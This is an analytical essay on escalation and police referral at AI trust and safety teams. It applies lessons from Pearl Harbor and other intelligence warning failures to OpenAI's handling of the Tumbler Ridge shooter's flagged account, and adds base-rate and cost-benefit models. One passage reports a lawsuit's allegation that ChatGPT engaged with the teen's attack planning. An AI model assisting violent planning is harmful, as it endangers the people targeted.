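# Lessons from intelligence warning failures for escalation inside AI trust and safety teams

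## The path from a flag to a decision, and what a warning failure is

A technology company's trust and safety team detects, reviews and acts on misuse of its product. At companies that run AI chatbots, some team members read conversations in which a user appears to be planning violence, and they sometimes have to judge whether to tell the police. This work drew wide public attention in early 2026, when OpenAI acknowledged that it had flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and that it had chosen in June 2025 not to tell the police.

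Governments have held inquiries into similar failures since the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Investigators have repeatedly found that somebody inside the government had evidence of what was coming, and that the evidence changed nothing. People who design review procedures at AI companies could borrow from the literature on how this happens, provided the two settings are alike enough.

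### The path OpenAI describes

OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety*, a post of 28 April 2026. Software first scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When one of these tools finds something, it raises a flag, which marks a conversation or account as possibly showing danger. People can also raise flags, through the user reports and notices from outsiders listed in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (updated in May 2026).

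Trained staff then review the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI includes this step because software may detect a worrying sign without identifying the user's intent. The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority. If the reviewer finds that the user broke the rules, OpenAI aims to revoke access at once, ban the user's other accounts and prevent new ones. The reviewer can also escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more expertise or authority.

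Escalated cases, a limited subset of all cases, go to an in-depth investigation. Staff assess the overall level of risk against what OpenAI calls structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The last step is referral, in which the company itself reports a user to the police or another outside body. The threshold is the written test a case must meet before referral. OpenAI's threshold is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which the company says it applies flexibly because a user may never spell out a target, a means and a time.

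A ban and a referral are separate decisions. A company can ban a user for threatening talk that falls short of its threshold for a referral, and OpenAI says it does not refer most of the users it bans for violence. It banned the Tumbler Ridge account but judged that the case fell short of the threshold.

In the post, OpenAI does not say who makes the final decision to call the police, how long any stage may take, or what the structured criteria are. OpenAI published the post ten months after the June 2025 case, so it doesn't establish how staff handled that case. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes an earlier, shorter version of the path, in which the system flags a conversation, a human reviewer looks at it, and the reviewer can report the user if the threat to others is imminent. OpenAI may have added the in-depth stage since then, or the stage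 may already have existed and OpenAI had not yet described it.

Few figures exist on what this process produces. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give figures for earlier quarters, the number of conversations behind the referrals, or the number of arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

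### What other companies publish

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes rules about what it may disclose but says much less about how it decides. Its privacy policy, quoted in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), lets the company share data with the police where it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm. Under a separate rule, when a government asks for data, Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in emergencies that may involve imminent physical harm or death.

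The clearest picture of Anthropic's path comes from an arrest in Florida. On 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a county sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and the messages went to a human review team because of their severity. That team then reported them. The outline matches OpenAI's. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), a commentary on this and one other Anthropic referral, the consultant Markus Brinsa complains that he can find no public account of who at the company decides, how fast, or against what threshold.

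Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review, followed by notices to the user, restrictions on the account after repeated violations, and a right of appeal. It has no provision on contacting the police. For developers who build on Gemini models, Google's *Abuse monitoring* says that the company keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days, and that authorised employees may confirm or correct the software's flags.

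Companies can differ this much because the law mostly leaves them to decide whether to alert the authorities. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, wrote after the Tumbler Ridge attack that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to do so.

### Two errors, and the failure this literature studies

A referral decision can go wrong in two ways. The company can fail to refer a real threat, which is a miss, or refer someone who was not going to cause harm, which is a false alarm.

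False alarms are harder to identify than the definition suggests. In August 2026 a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, he wrote this on a Friday and Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. The case looks like a false alarm, but it would look much the same if he had meant the threat and the police visit had deterred him.

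Misses are hidden for a different reason. Nobody complains when a reviewer closes a flag, whereas a banned user can appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 of the bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Those bans cover every kind of rule-breaking, and people who appeal are not a random sample, so the figures reveal little about violence cases in particular. But the company did learn from appeals, tens of thousands of times, that it had been too harsh. It has no comparable stream of complaints about being too lenient, and it may learn of such an error only after someone is hurt.

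A warning failure is a harm that occurred even though someone in the organisation had, and usually reported, evidence that it was coming. The problem is how people handled that evidence. When the software never raised a flag, the miss is a detection failure, and the remedy is better software.

Government-appointed commissions, inspectors general and scholars all write about warning failures. A commission led by a Supreme Court justice examined Pearl Harbor, and the 9/11 Commission studied the attacks of 11 September 2001. Inspectors general audit a government department from within; the one at the US Justice Department reviewed how the FBI had handled information before the 2001 attacks. Scholars then work through the records of such inquiries. All of them ask roughly the same questions: who knew, whom they told, and what happened to the message.

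The founding work is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which drew on the 39 volumes that a joint committee of Congress had published. According to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter argued that American officials had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy, and that they missed the attack because a mass of irrelevant material, which she called noise, surrounded the signals that mattered. She immediately qualified this by noting that no person or agency held all the signals at one time, and that none of the last-minute lists of likely targets included Pearl Harbor.

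One of her findings shows what the three questions can reveal. American codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages under the code name MAGIC. Only a handful of senior people saw the decrypted texts, and only briefly. Each assumed that the others who had read them would draw the same conclusions. The government had the information and a routine for passing it on, but no one had the time or the assignment to read the messages critically.

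The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, admired the book but thought its gloomy conclusions applied less to his own day because postwar reforms had removed many of the weaknesses she described. The later inquiries into the 11 September attacks give reason to doubt his view.

### How far the comparison holds

Trust and safety teams work under some of the same conditions. They look for events that almost never happen, and they have to judge from signs that mean little on their own. OpenAI notes that one message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal, before the event, is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". In both settings a warning passes through several levels, and someone can stop it at each one. Acting on a warning also has drawbacks. American forces had gone on alert in June, July and October 1941 before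 the attack came, and Wohlstetter considered how those alerts affected reactions in December. When a company makes a needless referral, the harm falls largely on the person the police visit.

A chatbot company has the evidence an intelligence agency would most like to have, which is the subject's own words, in order and in one place. The best-known lesson of 11 September, that agencies must pool the fragments they hold, therefore applies much less, because a reviewer does not need to ask another department for the rest of the conversation. Lessons about enemy deception also apply less. Japan ran an elaborate programme to mislead American analysts, whereas many chatbot users seem to write as though no one will read their messages. The woman arrested in Florida later said that she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff.

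A threat typed into a chatbot may be fiction, a joke or venting, and the words alone don't show whether the writer means it. Lessons about how people interpret ambiguous evidence therefore apply almost unchanged. A company that has the full text may also pass on only part of it. In a Brazilian case that OpenAI cites as a success, police arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer, who denies his guilt, argues that OpenAI gave investigators his queries without ChatGPT's replies.

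A trust and safety team also has fewer ways to resolve doubts about a report than an intelligence agency, which can order another intercept or send an agent to a port. The team can do little beyond reading more of the same account. Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that AI providers lack the context they would need to tell when a threat is real. The familiar advice to resolve doubts before raising the alarm is therefore of limited use to them.

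It is less clear what a company should do instead. Diab's point counts against forcing companies to judge what they cannot know. It can also support earlier referral, because the police can check whether there is a gun in the house and the company cannot. OpenAI grants that the police, families and others bring "critical authority, context and real-world reach". Whether to refer a doubtful case depends on how the police treat referrals. A company can reasonably send such cases if the police treat a referral as a question, but it should be fairly sure first if they treat it as an accusation and arrive armed. The response varies by police force, and the company has little control over it.

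The means of response differ too, though a company can do more than ban or refer a user. OpenAI also warns users and limits their access. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that it might pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's now get an alert if OpenAI shuts the teenager's account over violence. But all of these measures either act on an account or inform someone. A naval commander with a vague warning could put patrols in the air without first deciding that an attack was coming. Such precautions fit Wohlstetter's closing advice, which was to accept uncertainty and make plans that work in spite of it. The advice helps a company less, because it can protect the target only by telling someone. A ban can even be counterproductive,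 because the company loses sight of the person it was worried about unless that person opens another account and the company notices.

Privacy also weakens the lessons that call for wider circulation and earlier reporting. In a company, each added reader intrudes on a customer who has probably done nothing wrong, which complicates the natural response to the MAGIC story of letting more people read the messages. OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see partly to limit this intrusion. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist warned on michaelgeist.ca (2026) that making chatbot companies answerable for reporting what users write in private carries risks of its own. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law-journal article on mandatory reporting, also notes that officers at the door can startle people and that the encounter can escalate into serious harm. None of this is a reason to avoid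 giving a hard case to a second qualified reader, which intrudes little further on privacy and addresses the actual fault in the MAGIC routine.

Commercial interests can also affect whether a company refers a case. Intelligence services have interests too, and Wohlstetter documented a damaging rivalry between the Navy's war planners and its intelligence staff. But a referral can embarrass a company in a way that a warning of a Japanese attack could not embarrass the Navy, because the conversation includes the product's replies. OpenAI says it hesitates over uncertain reports because a police interrogation is distressing for someone who meant no harm. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports that a former employee named Marple said the company was also reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflects badly on its technology. That is one person's allegation about motive,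 and both explanations can be true. If the allegation is even partly right, remedies that assume everyone wants the right answer, such as better training for analysts, will help less in a company than they did in government, and it will matter more who can block a referral. Since Tumbler Ridge, fear of bad publicity may also give companies a reason to refer cases they would once have closed. A count of 200 referrals in a quarter cannot, on its own, show whether OpenAI has begun to do so.

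## The Tumbler Ridge case at OpenAI

Most public information about OpenAI's June 2025 decision comes from people with a stake in it. OpenAI has described the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister, statements to reporters and court filings. The families, survivors and provincial government now suing the company describe it differently. The Wall Street Journal has reported on discussions inside OpenAI, and other outlets have repeated its reporting. OpenAI has not published the case file, and no court has tested anyone's account.

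### June 2025

Both sides agree on the main events. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. Human reviewers then examined it to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the account warranted a referral. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, confirmed these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the attack.

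The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police. The outlets that relayed this report disagree about who decided against a referral. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says it was management, while Fortune (2026) says it was the employees themselves. Management may therefore have overruled people who had read the chats, or the employees may have judged the danger too slight to act on. In both versions, a group of people knew about the account and debated what to do.

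According to The Decoder, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company stopped at a ban because the activity did not amount to a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not catch her. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police.

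People at OpenAI read and discussed the chats on the first account, so if those chats were evidence of a coming attack, the case is a warning failure. If OpenAI is right that nobody there knew of the second account, that account is a detection failure, and no change to the escalation path would have helped. The two problems are easy to confuse now because much of the material that the plaintiffs cite dates from after the ban, so the reviewers of June 2025 could not have seen it.

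On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

### What OpenAI said after the attack

Two weeks later, on 24 February, OpenAI's representatives met Evan Solomon, the AI minister, and three other federal ministers. O'Leary's letter followed on the 26th. She explained the decision in one sentence, writing that, based on what the company could see when it banned the account, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. She did not say who "we" were, whether anyone had disagreed, or how close the case had come to meeting it.

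She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today, because it had since made its criteria more flexible. That makes it hard to argue that the reviewers simply had too little information. The chats on the first account had not changed, so the different decision must come from the different criteria. But OpenAI now knows what happened and has every reason to say it would act differently, and outsiders cannot check the claim without seeing both the chats and the criteria.

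O'Leary said experts worked on the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of that work came before the attack. OpenAI still did not reopen the June case, and the Canadian government has since asked it to re-examine old flags. O'Leary promised Solomon a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She also committed the company to periodically checking how sensitive its flagging software is to violence.

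In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the account it banned in June. Fortune reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Altman's regret does not show whether his staff misapplied the threshold or correctly applied a bad one.

### The lawsuits and the competing accounts

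Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, thirty more people who were at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, also filed suits. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims. Eby blamed the company for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September.

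These suits centre on the allegation that the people who assessed the account wanted to report it. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the chats to be a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia makes much the same allegation and says the company's leadership refused the advice. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, alleges in an amended complaint that became public on 8 December that the company rejected the team's recommendation twice, according to *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

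OpenAI's answer, as O'Leary told Solomon, is that it saw no credible and imminent planning. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. "We did not identify" may describe the company's final position, which it could have reached after an investigator argued the opposite. An investigator can also think a threat is credible, and want the police to know about it, while accepting that it is not imminent.

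If the team did make its recommendation twice, the second attempt is more informative than the first, because someone must have thought the case worth reopening after the first was rejected. How much more informative it is depends on whether the second recommendation contained new evidence or repeated the first to a more senior person.

The plaintiffs also differ on who overruled the investigators. British Columbia blames management in general. The September plaintiffs blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships under Chris Lehane, and they allege that Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to him. Kwon said both the investigators and the legal department report to him. According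 to EconoTimes, OpenAI also denied in a motion this December that Altman had any involvement.

Deidre Rushlow, a teacher and one of the September plaintiffs, makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but does not know first-hand. Her complaint also leaves open whether Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision. Kwon's denial is much more specific, and OpenAI's records could disprove it if it were false. The present evidence therefore supports the claim that someone overruled the investigators more strongly than the claim that global affairs did.

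The broader claim is not established either. In the replies that Bond and EconoTimes report, OpenAI directly disputes Lehane's role, Altman's role and the alleged motive. It responds less directly to the alleged recommendation, saying the case did not meet the threshold. This does not amount to an admission, since a company facing dozens of lawsuits has good legal reasons to say little about its internal discussions.

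Stacey alleges that concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation influenced the decision. Kwon told Bond that neither politics nor public relations was a factor, and OpenAI denied in its December motion that it had been protecting its valuation, its public image or a stock-market flotation. Tim Marple, a former employee, has said that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer embarrassing evidence, but according to Bond he was on the investigations team in 2024, so his criticism is at best evidence about the company's earlier habits.

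In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported a more ordinary source of disagreement. It described a 2025 meeting about roughly ten cases, when OpenAI was making 15 to 30 referrals a year. Investigators wanted to refer more, and lawyers stressed users' privacy. If the report is right, the investigators could have lost the argument over Van Rootselaar to colleagues worried about privacy, without anyone from public relations taking part. That is only an inference, because we can't tell from a standing disagreement over policy what anyone said about one account.

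The Journal's numbers also provide a baseline that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI announced more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, roughly seven to thirteen times what the Journal reported for an entire year, provided both counts cover the same kind of referral. At the older rate, OpenAI went to the police about once every two or three weeks across all ChatGPT conversations, so an employee who argued for a referral in June 2025 was asking for something the company rarely did.

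### The litigation in December 2026

OpenAI's first defence was that a court in British Columbia should hear the cases, and in September it moved to dismiss dozens of the claims on that ground. It said the shooting involved the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools, and that many of the witnesses and records are there. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report. Both arguments have some merit, because the evidence of what the police knew is in British Columbia and the evidence of how OpenAI reached its decision is presumably in California.

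By November, OpenAI had added a free-speech defence, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It also asked the court to keep the chat records sealed. According to Sharma, it had already refused to give them to the provincial government.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of the sealing request on 3 December. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's continuing investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, an American statute that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT. She also called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published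 many of the exchanges, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, mainly of practical guidance on weapons and explosives.

The amended complaints were due on the public docket on 8 December. The complete chat logs, which British Columbia had attached to its complaint as an exhibit, did not have to be made public then because the two sides must first negotiate over what should stay sealed, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The documents released so far have drawn attention mainly for the conversations they reveal, which are the subject of The Canadian Press' *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (2026). Reading these conversations can help an outsider judge how serious the warning was, but not learn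 who at OpenAI weighed it or what their reasons were.

In the December motion, which EconoTimes dates to the 6th, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It also defends the chatbot's conduct. By the company's count, ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and urged professional help over 500 times, and more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or any plaintiff. OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, according to Bot Mutiny.

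These totals are of limited use for judging the June decision. The absence of a named target fits OpenAI's statement that it saw no imminent plan. The refusals could count against the decision, because a reviewer ought to notice a long run of them on one account. But OpenAI's motion also describes how the shooter reacted to changes in ChatGPT in autumn 2025, months after the ban, so the totals probably cover both accounts. Assessing the reviewers' judgement would require the figures for the first account alone.

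The court has not ruled on OpenAI's liability and has scheduled a hearing on the motion for 11 February 2027. If the cases survive, they can proceed to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available for questioning. If Corley dismisses them, OpenAI's internal records may stay private.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner also asked OpenAI in February about its policies and practices and about its products' interactions with the shooter. The commissioner's office says the company did not comply, and in September the office ordered it to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information and whether its responses can influence behaviour, so even full compliance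 might not explain the referral decision.

### What nobody outside the company can yet know

Outsiders still do not know who made the final decision not to refer the case. Kwon has said who did not make it and whom the investigators report to, but not who made it. There may have been no single decision-maker. A dozen people can discuss a case until the proposal to refer it lapses, with each believing that someone else settled the matter.

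The public also doesn't know what the decision-maker had read. That person may have judged Van Rootselaar directly, by reading every flagged conversation and finding no sign of a plan, or may have seen only a short summary and relied on someone else's judgement of her and choice of what to include. It would also matter whether the investigators' alleged recommendation reached the decision-maker with its reasons. Corley noted that the shooter had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with her mental health. If she did so on the first account, a careful reader might have taken it as a reason for concern or as a sign that she was venting, but the public cannot tell whether the decision-maker saw it.

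It is harder still to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's lawyers wrote that a single telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", not that it would have. The police already knew Van Rootselaar, and their earlier contact with her had not prevented the shooting, so another report might have changed little. But a referral would also have let officers compare the chats with what they already had on file, whereas OpenAI had only what she typed.

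Timing complicates both arguments. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a police visit in June 2025 would have needed a lasting effect to prevent it, such as treatment or the removal of any guns within her reach. If O'Leary is right that no imminent planning was visible, the officers might have found none either and closed the matter. They would still have had the report on file if anyone raised a new concern that autumn.

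If the chats on the first account showed a serious danger, OpenAI should have called the police in June, even if the police would have failed to act. If the chats did not show such a danger, the later attack does not make OpenAI's decision wrong.

Police records could reduce the guesswork about prevention. A group of media outlets went to court and obtained hundreds of pages, but *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) describes them as heavily redacted. Complete files would show what the police knew and did before February 2026, but readers would still have to infer what the police would have done with a call from OpenAI.

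## Rare threats, false alarms and the cost of each error

OpenAI's reviewers faced Wohlstetter's problem of telling signals from noise. In June 2025 they read other accounts besides Van Rootselaar's, and nobody outside the company knows what those looked like. If hers was far more alarming than the rest, closing it was a bad mistake. If dozens of users wrote similar things that month and hurt nobody, a reviewer had little reason to single her out.

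### The grid of the harbour

In September 1941 Japan's foreign ministry told Nagao Kita, its consul in Honolulu, to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships were in each. American listeners intercepted the message but had to send it to Washington for decryption. According to *Japanese gather preliminary data on Pearl Harbor*, an article on the History website, it went by sea because flights were infrequent. Short-staffed codebreakers got to it in mid-October, and officials dismissed it as unimportant. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), which re-examined the responsibility of the two American commanders in Hawaii, notes that Washington never told the commanders about the request.

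In October, the message was one of many. Japanese consular staff routinely reported on American ships and bases, and an official could take the grid for a tidier way of filing the same reports. The message looks like an order for a bombing map to anyone who reads it after 7 December. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* describes how officials lost some clues among signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, while bureaucracy delayed other clues and secrecy kept some from the people who needed them. In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling attributed the danger to "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few familiar threats.

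Later historians of codebreaking think noise mattered less. The Department of Defense's *A New View of Pearl Harbor* traces the Americans' failure to locate the strike force to a shortage of codebreakers. A history from the Naval History and Heritage Command adds that only Japanese naval messages, which nobody had yet decrypted, contained the fleet's movements. If so, officials never had the best signal. Those who dismissed the grid message still made a mistake. A more careful reading would have shown them that Japan was interested in the harbour, but probably not that carriers were on their way. On this view Pearl Harbor was partly a detection failure, as was the case of Van Rootselaar's second account, if OpenAI is right that nobody there knew of it.

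### Judging a warning when the outcome is known

Wohlstetter remarked that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who acknowledges in *Hindsight bias* that she strongly influenced him, set out to measure this effect. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, described three experiments. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. The others also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, which in most cases was false. In one group of students, those without the extra sentence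 gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than those who had read only the description, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

He then asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess what uninformed students had answered, it was 8.7. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students thought important. Those who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution from their defeats. The effect was proportionally largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which is discouraging for anyone judging a missed attack.

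Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, and one success. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a moderately large effect. Researchers have also found the bias outside the laboratory. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed a literature of more than 800 papers, including work on medical diagnoses and terrorist attacks. The effect seems real, but the 10.8-point figure comes from students and short passages, so it isn't a suitable correction for a court case.

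Everyone who reads the Tumbler Ridge chats now knows the outcome, as Fischhoff's informed students did, and trying to ignore it will probably help only a little. A fairer test would mix the first account with others that OpenAI flagged in the same month, and ask readers who did not know the outcome which ones they would refer. Hindsight bias is a reason to distrust the feeling that the answer was obvious, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were right, and the results might still reflect badly on them.

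### How few flagged cases are real

An invented example shows how hard such a test would be even for good reviewers. A company reviews 50,000 flagged accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. The base rate, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, is therefore one in 5,000. The company uses three successive reviews, and only the cases that one review escalates reach the next. The first review escalates 80% of the real threats and 2% of the harmless cases. The second escalates 70% of the real threats and 5% of the harmless cases that reach it, and the third escalates 60% and 20%.

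| Stage (invented figures) | Real threats left | Harmless cases left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 10 | 49,990 | 0.02% |
| After the first | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| After the second | 5.6 | 50 | 10% |
| After the third | 3.4 | 10 | 25% |

The company refers everyone who is left, which is about 3.4 real threats and 10 false alarms. About three in four referrals are wrong, although the reviewers refer only one harmless user in 5,000. The company also misses more than six of the ten attackers, even though each review catches most of the real threats that reach it.

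If the company dropped the third review, it would refer 5.6 real threats and 50 harmless users. It would catch about 2.2 more attackers but raise 40 more false alarms, or about 18 for each additional attacker caught. If it also dropped the second review, it would catch another 2.4 attackers and raise another 950 false alarms, or nearly 400 for each additional attacker.

How often reviewers are right depends on how common real threats are, as well as on skill. If there were 100 real threats among the 50,000 accounts, the same three reviews would yield about 34 real threats and 10 false alarms, so about three in four referrals would be correct. OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in a quarter are consistent with either scenario.

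When threats are rare, the people who receive warnings also come to trust them less. In the example, one in ten cases that reach the third review is a real threat. A reviewer who gets twenty of these cases has a 12% chance of seeing no real threat among them. That reviewer may conclude that the earlier reviewers are raising too many false alarms, even though they are doing what the company expects.

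An officer who had been through the alerts of June, July and October 1941 without an attack had some reason to trust the next warning less. The earlier alerts were evidence about the quality of the warnings, but they did not make Japan less dangerous, and relations with Japan were deteriorating throughout.

High volume can have the same effect on people who still trust the warnings. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A reviewer in that position has to read faster or leave some of it unread.

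### When a referral is worth making

Whether a company should accept 18 more false alarms to catch one more attacker depends on how bad each error is, and on what the police can do with a referral. Four quantities are enough to state the choice:

- p is the chance that the threat is real.
- q is the chance that a referral prevents the harm, if the threat is real.
- L is the loss from an attack.
- C is the cost of a false alarm.

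A referral prevents the loss only if the threat is real and the police succeed in stopping it, so its expected benefit is p·q·L. It does harm if the user was never going to hurt anyone. The chance of that is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·C. The company should refer when the benefit is larger:

p·q·L > (1 − p)·C

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of a real threat at which a referral is worthwhile:

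p > C / (C + q·L)

Suppose that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a referral to the police always prevented the attack, the company should refer any case with more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. If referrals work one time in ten, the minimum rises to about 1%. If they work one time in a hundred, it rises to about 9%, and if the company thinks they never work, it should not refer any case.

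The rule also applies to the third review in the invented example. The cases it closes include 2.2 real threats and 40 harmless users, so about 5% of them are real. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the company would do better to refer them all, as long as referrals prevent more than about 2% of attacks. If an attack is only 100 times as bad, referrals would have to prevent about 18%. The second review is much easier to defend, because even at 1,000 to one, dropping it as well would make sense only if referrals prevented at least 40% of attacks.

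The rule leaves out some effects of a referral. A harmless but desperate user might get help because an officer called, and a clumsy visit might push a dangerous user to act sooner. Some people will also object to weighing privacy against other benefits, because they regard it as a right that no benefit can outweigh. That is a serious objection to referring anyone on thin evidence. But a company that refers some users and closes other cases implicitly accepts some number of false alarms for each attack prevented, even if nobody there has calculated it.

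Nobody has measured q for AI referrals, and a Florida case shows why that is hard. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a summary of a USA Today report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, and officers checked on the woman. She had saved screenshots of his harassment and threats, and the police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges in return for eight years' probation and no prison.

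The referral plainly helped the police, but it may not have prevented a killing, because the man might never have attempted one. His lawyer said he owned no guns, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. According to the same report, the man wrote in March that he would kill her by the end of the month. If he had kept to that date, the sheriff's office would have received his messages weeks too late. Neither account includes the date when OpenAI contacted the FBI, so the delay could have arisen at either organisation.

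The case suggests that q is likely to be higher when a user has an identifiable target. The officers could visit this man's target, ask what she knew and compare her answers with the chats. They could not do this with a user who wrote about violence against nobody in particular.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

A company that worries about missing threats might ask a second person to read every doubtful case and let either reader escalate it. How much this helps depends on whether the two readers make different mistakes. If each misses 30% of real threats and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same threat only 9% of the time. But if they make the same mistakes, perhaps because both learned from the same training slides that a threat with no named victim is just venting, they will miss the same 30% and the second reading will catch no additional threats. Shared assumptions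 also undermine a second reading meant to catch false alarms, because the second reader will be alarmed by whatever alarmed the first.

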